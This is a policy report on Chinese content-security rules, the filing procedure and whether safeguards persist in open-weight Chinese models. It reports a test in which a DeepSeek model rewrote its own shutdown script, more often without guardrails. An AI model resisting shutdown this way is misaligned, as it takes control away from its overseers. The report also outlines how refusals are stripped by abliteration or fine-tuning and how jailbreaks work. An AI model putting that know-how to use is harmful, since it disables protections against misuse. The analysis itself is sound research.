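# Chinese content-security rules and the incentives of Chinese open-weight developers to build lasting safeguards

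## Open weights, safeguards and the four developers

China requires companies to test a generative AI service for forbidden content before they offer it to the public. They submit the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, in a procedure called filing (*beian*). Several of these companies also publish their models for anyone to download. The best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and their models are among the most capable available for download. A company can correct or switch off a service on its own servers, but not a copy on someone else's machine. Whether the Chinese tests leave any lasting protection in those copies, especially against cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, depends on where developers put that protection.

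### Open weights

A language model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) distinguish open-weight models from strictly open-source ones in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford survey of Chinese models. Many people take strict open source to include the training data and code, which developers rarely publish. Most open-weight releases come with a licence. MIT and Apache 2.0, two standard software licences, permit nearly any use, including modification and redistribution.

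Downloading a large model is easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes at reduced numerical precision. The IT Home reporter 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that a home computer with a consumer graphics card cannot run the model. A company or a well-funded group can rent the hardware. Some Chinese model families also include versions small enough to run on a smartphone.

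The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's benchmark score and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

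### Three places where protection can sit

A developer can put filters, known as service-level safeguards or guardrails, around a hosted service. A filter is a separate program, often a small model that classifies text, that checks each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. It runs on the provider's servers and is not included in the download. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script for shutting it down. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), the model did so 12% of the time with the provider's guardrails and 40% of the time without them. The test concerned the model's own conduct, not misuse by a user, but anyone who runs the weights alone is using the model without those guardrails.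 The article also reports that DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights.

Developers also train refusals into the model. They collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the weights until the model also refuses harmful requests outside the collection. Anyone who downloads the weights gets this refusal behavior along with most of the knowledge needed to answer the requests, because the training changes what the model outputs but erases little of what it could output.

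A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain documents from the training data. Alibaba combined this filtering with safety training in Qwen4-Max, its newest flagship. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company kept data for defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws, removed data aimed at attack skills, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a break-in) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

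A model that was never trained on the material has a real gap in its knowledge. If it learned the material and was then trained to suppress it, it may still hold that knowledge, in which case the gap is closer to a refusal. Refusals and gaps are both model-level safeguards, meaning that training produces them and they are distributed with the weights.

Political controls, meaning refusals, omissions and official phrasing on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, can sit in any of the same places. How a company builds its compliance system therefore matters, because if it passes the Chinese tests with filters around its service, the weights it publishes may contain no changes made to pass them.

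### One harmful request in three settings

Suppose a user asks for a working exploit against a known flaw in hospital software.

On the developer's guarded service, an input filter checks the request first. If the filter flags it, the service returns a standard reply and the model never runs. If the filter misses it, the model will probably refuse, since refusal training covers requests of this sort. If the model answers anyway, the output filter can still cut the answer off. The provider also has a record of the account, can close it, and can tighten the filter for every user the next day. If all of these safeguards fail, the answer is still limited by what the model knows.

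When a user downloads the weights and runs them on a rented server, the filters, the account and the record are gone, but the refusals and the gaps in knowledge remain. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examines Chinese models in this condition. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded Zhipu's and DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. In the safeguard tests, the Chinese models ran without added filters, while the American models ran with theirs switched on, as the public gets them. The tests fairly show what each kind of release makes possible, but they don't cover Zhipu's or DeepSeek's hosted services, which CAISI did not query and which might have done better.

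A more determined user can try to remove the refusals by altering their copy of the model. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights so that the pattern no longer forms. Another is fine-tuning, in which the user trains the model further, in this case on examples of compliance with harmful requests. If either works, only the gaps in the model's knowledge remain, and the user can fill those by training the model on the missing material, pasting a technical manual into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. CAISI concludes that safeguards on open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they stand up to prompts. It tested no model whose refusals someone had removed, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse these models.

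### Jailbreaks, tampering and tamper resistance

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. For example, a user might present a request for a software exploit as part of a novel or as homework for a security course. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts with the same refusals in place. Jailbreaks work on both hosted services and downloaded copies, though the provider of a hosted service can block one it notices.

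Tampering means changing a model's weights so that its safeguards stop working. It requires having the weights, and its effect lasts. One competent person can do it and upload the altered model for everyone else to use. People already commonly upload altered models, mostly for innocent reasons. *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that 63% of the new fine-tuned or derivative models that appeared on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models.

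Good results against jailbreaks therefore offer little assurance that a model resists tampering. In its cyber tests, CAISI tries 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reports on the most effective one. A model could withstand all 30 and still stop refusing harmful requests after modest fine-tuning.

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model-level safeguard survives tampering. Researchers usually measure it by the training effort an attacker needs to defeat the safeguard, in training steps, examples or computing cost. No safeguard can stop an attacker with unlimited means, who could train a new model from scratch. A safeguard is useful if defeating it takes more effort than the attacker's next best option, which may be another downloadable model with weaker protection. It also has to leave the model fit for ordinary work, including the harmless fine-tuning for which many people choose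 open weights.

### *Anquan*: safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". It appears in the terms for food safety (*shipin anquan*), cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*). A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may be about accidents with powerful models, hackers, forbidden political content or the stability of the state, and often covers several of these. Translators have to choose an English word, and their choice can suggest a narrower subject than the original. "Content security" (*neirong anquan*), the usual term for controls on what a service may output, contains the same word.

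A recent notice from Zhipu uses the ambiguous term *anquan pinggu*, which can mean either "safety assessment" or "security assessment". On 23 November 2026 the company opened its new model, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its coding service. Access through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model, would follow after an *anquan pinggu*, according to *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经). The first translation suggests tests for dangerous capabilities, while the second suggests the regulatory exercise that providers complete for the CAC, which has the same name in Chinese. Subscribers already had the model by then, which fits poorly with a check that comes before public launch but does not rule one out. What the assessment measures would settle the question, since a list of banned topics points to content control and a threshold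 for help with pathogens or exploits points to preventing misuse.

### The four developers

**DeepSeek** is a private startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which finances it. *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026) reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, regards consumer and business products as interim results of research towards artificial general intelligence. The company did, however, set up a product department in October 2026. It charges API customers by the token, a fragment of a word, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) cites outside estimates that its gross margin on these sales is as high as 90%. The same article covers DeepSeek's October model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, which has public weights and an MIT licence. The V4.1 Flash line was handling large-scale user traffic in early December, according to *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026).

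**Alibaba's Qwen team** is part of the cloud-computing arm of a large listed company. Alibaba uses the models to win business and government customers for its cloud. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and offers it only through its own API and apps. The previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, came out in August 2026 and was the first of the Max line with public weights, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba still plans to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models.

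**Moonshot** is a private startup whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent. For 2026 it chose to focus on agents, products that carry out long tasks for the user, and stopped pursuing user numbers for their own sake. It launched K3.1 Pro under its Kimi brand in its chat, work and coding products and through an API. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that API customers pay $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days the public could use the model only as a service.

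**Zhipu** was the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, in Hong Kong in January 2026. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and its early backers included state entities. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and reports that revenue has doubled every year since 2022. Zhipu plans to publish the weights of GLM-5.4 "in a responsible way" but gave no date when it launched the model. The weights of the previous model, GLM-5.3, are public, and its Hugging Face page lists a licence specific to that model. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in 2025.

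| Developer | Type of company | Latest flagship, December 2026 | Weights public? | Licence | Source of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private startup, offshoot of a hedge fund | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | Yes | MIT | API sales; financing from High-Flyer |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Cloud arm of a listed technology group | Qwen4-Max | No (Qwen3.8-Max: yes) | No open licence; Qwen3 (2025) had Apache 2.0 | Cloud services, API sales |
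| Moonshot | Private startup with big-tech investors | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, since 4 November | Kimi K2 (2025) had a modified MIT licence | API sales, paid plans for Kimi products |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.4 | Not at launch; planned (GLM-5.3: yes) | GLM-5.3 has its own licence | Coding subscriptions, API sales |

The income column lists what the companies sell, not how much they earn from each product. None of them earns much directly from downloads. Meinhardt and colleagues describe an indirect strategy in which developers use free models to attract many users and hope to steer some of them to paid products.

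### Three questions

A downloaded model that refuses harmful requests is weak evidence that the Chinese rules cause developers to train safety into their models, at least until other explanations have been checked. A developer might pass the tests with filters alone, and it might train refusals for reasons unrelated to the CAC, such as foreign customers or its standing among researchers.

A company that has assembled testers, training data and classifiers for political content could also use them to prevent misuse involving exploits and pathogens, at modest extra cost. It could just as well do only what the content-security test covers.

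Even if tamper resistance worked, these developers might not adopt it. It would cost money to build and might make their models harder to adapt, and ease of adaptation is much of what attracts their users.

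## What Chinese content-security rules require, and whether they cover released weights

Two documents contain most of the requirements for Chinese developers. The CAC and six other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. These are binding but written in general terms. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, turns those terms into tests with sample sizes and pass marks. China has no general AI law. One has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as not yet enacted.

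### The Interim Measures

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology but have not offered such a service to the mainland public. The Measures therefore cover a chatbot app that anyone in Shanghai can install, but not a bank's internal drafting tool. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides an unofficial English translation.

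Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars them from producing content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or the nation's image, advocates terrorism, or promotes ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also forbids false and harmful information. Providers must take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and train models, and must respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation.

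Article 9 makes providers legally responsible as content producers, so a chatbot company is directly responsible for what its model writes. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, point out that Chinese regulators had never before treated AI service providers this way. Earlier internet rules distinguished content producers from platforms, which were generally liable only if they knew or should have known about the offending material.

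A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, remove it, report it and correct the cause through measures such as further training of the model (Article 14). The April 2023 draft gave companies three months to do that training, but the final text dropped this deadline.

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase. The draft Measures had required an assessment of every generative AI service before launch, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Scholars disagree on whether the Article 17 filing is simple registration or effectively a licence, as ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes.

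Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### The standard and its legal weight

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the full text of GB/T 45654-2025 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the May 2024 draft, Bit Wise expected the standard to become binding in practice because companies have to document their compliance when they file. The final text also lists filing among the activities it supports. CSET's editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while competition is fierce and new models appear so quickly.

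The standard replaced TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 with nearly the same tests. Alibaba's cloud company helped draft both, Zhipu helped draft the 2024 document, and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard. Moonshot is not listed as a drafter of either.

The main body of the standard contains the requirements, including a 90% pass mark for the model's answers. Two appendices, both labeled "for reference", list the risks and describe how to test for them, so the sizes of the question banks and the pass marks for refusals have a weaker status than the 90% figure. In TC260-003, the list of risks was part of the requirements.

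### The 31 risks

The first appendix sorts 31 risks into five categories: violations of socialist core values (8), discrimination (9), commercial violations (5), violations of other people's rights (7), and failure to meet the needs of specialised services such as medical information (2). The first category combines political offences with pornography and violence, so the table below regroups the risks by kind of harm.

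| Kind of harm | Risks in the standard | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Subversion of state power; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to unity or stability; promotion of terrorism or extremism | 4 |
| Social | Ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity and pornography; false and harmful information; nine kinds of discrimination | 12 |
| Commercial | Infringement of intellectual property; breaches of business ethics; disclosure of trade secrets; unfair competition; other violations | 5 |
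| Personal rights | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; breaches of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations | 7 |
| Quality | Gross inaccuracy; answers of no help to the user | 2 |
| Anything else illegal | Other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations | 1 |

Some of these categories could go in another row. Terrorism is a social harm as well as a political one, and officials can apply the label "false and harmful information" to a report they find inconvenient as easily as to a fake cancer cure.

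Political risks are a small part of the list, but developers have to do more about them. The standard requires keywords and refusal questions only for the first two categories, 17 risks in all, and sets a higher minimum number of questions for them in the question bank. Bit Wise suggests this means political censorship is the minimum regulators will insist on.

### Screening the training data

Before collecting from a data source, such as a website, data supplier or open dataset, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", which covers the 29 risks in the first four categories, the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the material again and discards any source over the limit.

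The remaining data goes through keyword filters, classifiers or manual checks. Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

These checks affect the weights directly. They may remove an entire online archive from the training data if it contains a lot of writing about a forbidden political subject, but they probably allow a collection of working exploits, because none of the 29 risks describes it.

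The standard refers developers to two companion standards for more detail, GB/T 45652 on pre-training and fine-tuning data and GB/T 45674 on annotation, the labelling of examples for training. It separates annotation that makes a model more capable from annotation that makes its answers safer. At least one reviewer must approve every safety example. Bit Wise reports that a draft of the annotation standard called for safety examples to make up at least 30% of the total. In GB/T 45654 itself, annotation rules for all 31 risks are optional.

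Compliance is hard to check from outside. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that rules on tracing data and respecting intellectual property are difficult to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies can use forbidden data and hide it. In April 2024, Alibaba asked for fewer controls on training data, with more of the remaining risk handled by restricting outputs. Companies can restrict outputs with service-level filters.

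### Testing the answers

Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. It must contain at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist core values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so developers choose the subjects of the other 7,500. Keyword lists help developers filter training data, screen what users type and check what the model writes.

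The tests themselves use banks of questions, which the developer updates every month. There are three pass marks.

| What the test measures | Question bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | At least 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | At least 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Required refusals | At least 500 questions on the first 17 risks | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
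| Wrongful refusals | At least 500 questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The limit on wrongful refusals stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The questions a model should answer must include at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, national image, history and revolutionary martyrs, and the model may refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300. It therefore has to discuss China's political system in terms that reviewers accept, and a list of banned words is not enough to achieve that. The developer of a specialised model may omit questions on subjects the model does not deal with, but must then add those subjects to the questions the model should refuse.

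The acceptable-answer test applies to model-generated content, which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. Filtering out bad answers before they reach the user cannot raise the score, so a developer who relied on output filters alone could fail. The standard also calls for developers to treat safe output as a main measure of quality during training, and suggests fine-tuning on safety examples as one method. Assessors look for records of that work. These provisions give developers a reason to change the model's weights.

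That reason has limits, because a developer can change the raw output without changing the weights. Many services place standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation, and the standard does not exclude them from the test. The refusal test also does not repeat the definition of raw output, so a developer might argue that a question blocked by a keyword list counts as a refusal. Hosted services need filters in any case, because providers must screen what users type. Providers must also suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material and employ staff to monitor the service. TC260-003 set the threshold for action at three violations in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each provider choose its own threshold.

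Developers write the questions and run the tests themselves, or hire a firm to do so. Bit Wise notes that the draft did not call for red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to trick the model into a forbidden answer. The final standard does not call for it either. A model can therefore pass by responding well to plain questions and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. The authorities also run their own tests as part of filing, and these may be harder.

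### How much a model can fail and still pass

The 90% pass mark applies to the sample as a whole, so a model can pass even if it fails every question on some risks. For example, if a developer spreads 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, a model that gives unacceptable answers to every question on three risks and acceptable answers to all the others scores about 90.3%.

The rules require the bank to hold at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the developer decides what the remaining 870 of the 2,000 are about. The test sample is a random draw from the whole bank, with no quota and no separate pass mark for any risk.

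If a bank has exactly 2,000 questions and 50 of them cover a given risk, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of those 50. A model that fails all of these but passes the rest scores about 97.5%. If only 20 questions in the bank cover the risk, the score is about 99%. A model that failed every question on all five commercial risks, each with the minimum number of questions, would still score about 95%. The four political risks together would make up about 100 of the sampled questions, so a model that failed all of them would score around 90% and have roughly an even chance of passing.

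The minimums are fixed numbers of questions, so a larger bank can dilute them. In a bank of 10,000 questions, a category with 50 would supply only about five of the 1,000 in the sample.

The refusal test is stricter. If a developer spreads 500 questions evenly over the 17 risks, a model that refuses every question except those on one risk will refuse about 94% and fail. But the minimum for each risk is 20 questions, or 4% of a bank of 500. If the risk the model misses has only 20 questions, the model would refuse about 96% and probably pass. If it missed two such risks, it would refuse about 92% and almost certainly fail.

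A developer therefore has little room to neglect political content but a good deal of room to neglect trade secrets or privacy. Few would use even the little room they have on subversion, because a single bad answer could cause more trouble with the authorities than a low score. The test needs no questions on subjects missing from the list.

### Cyberattacks and weapons

None of the standard's 31 risks is about helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. It does not mention malware or weapons anywhere.

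A developer could write a question about making nerve gas and file it under the standard's entries on terrorism, national security, harm to physical health or content prohibited by other laws, but the standard doesn't require this. The terrorism entry concerns the *promotion* of terrorism, so it clearly covers an essay praising a bombing but is a weaker fit for instructions on making the explosive.

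The standard does require providers to guard the model itself against attack. They must watch for malicious inputs, audit their software for vulnerabilities and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how it responds. A provider could do all of this and still offer a model that writes exploits for anyone who asks. CSET's translators used "safety" rather than "security" in most of the text because they found the standard mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse.

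The rule on refusals could work against misuse safeguards. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal and unhealthy information, and it must answer all others. A request for a pathogen with pandemic potential is surely extreme, but a request to turn a published software flaw into a working exploit looks like ordinary programming, so a developer who followed the rule literally would have the model answer it. In practice, the rule puts little pressure on developers to allow such requests, because the questions that test for wrongful refusals must cover China and personal characteristics such as gender, age and health, but need not cover computer security.

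CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of the final standard's predecessor, TC260-003, tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks. It asks them to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that people use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. Bit Wise reports that the drafters had removed this passage by May 2024, and it is absent from the final standard.

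Its removal had limited effect because the passage was in chapter 4 of TC260-003, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. No question bank or pass mark depended on it, so a company could have ignored it and still reported that it met every requirement.

The Interim Measures contain one duty that covers misuse. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activities, Article 14 requires it to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report to the authorities. This would cover a person who used a hosted chatbot to write ransomware. But the duty applies only when the provider discovers the misuse, which is only possible on the hosted service.

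### Whether publishing weights counts as a service

Neither the Measures nor the standard mentions publishing model weights. If a Chinese laboratory uploads weights to Hugging Face but offers no app, website or API in mainland China, whether the rules apply depends on how one reads "service".

On the narrow reading, the laboratory has no obligations under the Measures, because Article 2 covers those who use the technology to provide a content-generating service to the mainland public, and this laboratory has only released weights. Article 22 supports the distinction by defining generative AI *technology* as models and related techniques, and a *provider* as someone who uses that technology to provide a service.

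段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) say in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that the final text of the Measures excludes development work that provides no service to the mainland public, and that this greatly reduces the burden on companies still building a model. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of the costs and benefits of open-weight release, also place research and internal use outside the Measures. None of the three sources deals directly with public downloads of model weights, which are no longer internal use.

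The drafting history slightly supports the narrow reading. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up comparison of the draft and final versions, shows that Article 2 of the draft covered those who "develop or use" generative AI products to serve the mainland public. The final version deleted "develop" and added the exemption. But the draft already required a service to the public, so the deletion alone does not prove that the drafters meant to exclude developers who publish their work.

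The standard's rules for models that run on a user's own device also fit the narrow reading. Such a service must be activated through official channels, include a module that checks output against keyword lists, keep safety logs and receive updates whenever the device is online. These duties make sense for a phone maker that ships an assistant with its handsets, but a developer who only posts weights has no activation step and no way to push updates. If the drafters had wanted the standard to cover weight releases, they would presumably have written duties that such a developer could perform.

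The case for the broad reading begins with the definition of a provider, which includes those who offer services through programmable interfaces "and other means". A regulator could argue that releasing a free, ready-to-run model is one of those other means because it gives the public a way to generate content. Zou and Zhang criticise the definition for not separating companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) from companies that build applications on them, and for imposing the same duties on both. They also accept that research and development fall outside the Measures. A company that builds and publishes a model is somewhere between providing a service and doing research and development.

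Article 17 refers to those who provide *services*, but some writers describe its filing duty as if it applied to models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the article as a duty to register models and pass an assessment before deployment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly finds that the Chinese system reaches the model through filing and assessment before release. These summaries fairly describe what happens to most Chinese models, since most of the well-known ones are used in a public service, but they do not show that offering a model for download counts as providing a service.

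A February 2025 decision of the Hangzhou Internet Court offers some guidance by analogy. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes the case, a copyright dispute over images of the fictional character Ultraman. The defendant ran a platform offering LoRA models, small sets of extra weights that adapt an image generator to a particular style or character. The court held that the platform was a generative AI service provider and had failed in its duty of care under the Measures. It relied on three facts: the defendant served end users directly, had adapted an open-source model for specific uses and made money from the results. Just Security infers that a more neutral technology supplier would carry less responsibility. A developer who only publishes weights looks more like that supplier, but the court did not have to decide such a case.

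The narrow reading fits the text better and is consistent with policy writing from 2026. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes the rules as unusually well developed for services hosted in China, and treats a ban on releasing weights as a step Beijing could take, by legal or other means, but has not taken. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) expects a security review for the most capable open weights, which would add little if Article 17 already required one. A regulator with broad powers could still adopt the wider reading without any change to the text.

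The question is less pressing for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, because all of them also run public services. One could argue that they therefore lose the exemption altogether. The official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI and have not provided a service to the mainland public. It is unclear whether a company with a public chatbot can claim the exemption for a separate project. Losing it would not by itself make a download a service, though, and the duties in Article 17 would still attach to the service.

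Neither the Measures nor the standard requires a company's published weights to match those behind its public service. On the narrow reading, a company could put one version through the tests and publish another, such as the base model from before safety training, without breaking any rule in either document.

Websites that host models face separate pressure. The newsletter China Policy reports that the CAC's Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns, recurring drives to clean up online content, now extend to open-source communities. A host can face penalties if it fails to verify users' identities, keep emergency procedures or promptly remove problematic models and datasets. This lets the authorities get a model taken off a Chinese site after publication, but it is not a pre-release test.

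### Downstream services and filed models

A company that downloads open weights and builds a public chatbot on them is clearly a provider under the Measures. It takes on the duties of a content producer even though someone else trained the model. It is less clear whether the company must choose a model that the original developer has filed.

TC260-003 required anyone providing a service based on a third party's foundation model to use one that was on file with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. Bit Wise found Chinese lawyers who read it more leniently. They thought a company could not offer an unfiled model as it was, but could still get approval if it fine-tuned the model enough and showed that the result complied. The May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the clause, and the final version does not restore it. Article 7 of the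 Measures still requires providers to use foundation models "that have lawful sources", but it does not mention filing.

Companies still have an easier route to compliance if they use a model that is already on file. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes two routes for public services that can influence opinion. Full filing goes through the provincial CAC office to the national one. Registration is for services that directly call a filed model's capabilities, through an API or by other means. A company that fine-tunes downloaded weights may not qualify for registration, because it is no longer using the model in the form that its developer filed.

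Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering AI projects on campus, asks teams that fine-tune an existing model whether it is Chinese or foreign, whether they got it through a commercial agreement or as free open source, and whether it is on file. If it is, they must give the filing number, the date and the organisation that filed it. Teams can also tick "no". The form applies to only one university and creates no legal duty, but customers who ask such questions give Chinese developers a commercial reason to file a model they also give away.

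## How filing works in practice and what developers built to pass it

Before offering a chatbot to the mainland public, a company goes through two procedures with the CAC. It registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality, and then files the model, which can take months. Bit Wise described both procedures for ChinaTalk in 2024 after interviewing Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through them. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, and they said the procedures kept changing.

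The CAC created the algorithm registry in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app, and companies had ten working days after launch to register. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that early AI regulation taught CAC officials which information from companies was useful and which interventions were technically feasible. When chatbots arrived, the CAC kept the registry and added a second procedure that included a test before launch.

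This history helps explain why scholars disagree over whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang relied on lawyers who saw many firms simply register their assessments with a local CAC office. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better, because officials get access before launch and can keep the service offline.

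### From self-assessment to filing number

The Guangzhou bureau's guide sets out the procedure in roughly this order:

1. The company registers itself and then its algorithm on the CAC's website. It submits a self-assessment and a description of how the algorithm works, which it must also make public.
2. It notifies the provincial CAC office and receives a filing form.
3. It tests its own model and writes a security assessment. It adds its user agreement, privacy policy, annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
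4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model, following the office's feedback, and submits again.
5. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. A company that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails has to file again.
6. The CAC adds the service to a public list.

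According to *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues that covers Chinese policy up to May 2026, developers disclose the model's size and architecture, the sources of its training data and the ratio of domestic to foreign material in their filing documents. They also have to show that the data is legal and describe how they filtered it.

The Guangzhou guide requires companies to supply some test accounts with their moderation rules switched on and others with them switched off. This lets officials see the model's unfiltered answers, which fits the national standard's focus on raw output. A developer that relied on filters alone would be showing them a model with no safety training. However, the guide does not specify how officials weigh the two sets of answers, or whether a model must pass without moderation.

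Companies that qualify for the shorter registration route do not submit a security assessment report.

### What officials ask

The CAC has not published its test questions. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and the startup 01.AI (summarised in Euronews, 2024, and Marketing-Interactive). Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, and officials also reviewed training data and safety processes. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security was the main concern.

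They were less sure who does the testing. Some said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that these offices just forward documents to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces. Some also said that the CAC had outsourced testing, but Bit Wise could not identify the agencies involved.

Testing can take several rounds, and the company fine-tunes its model between them until officials are satisfied. After launch, the CAC appears to stay in contact with the provider, much as it does with social media platforms.

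### The number of filed services

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications that call a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from ChinaTalk for 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

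| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

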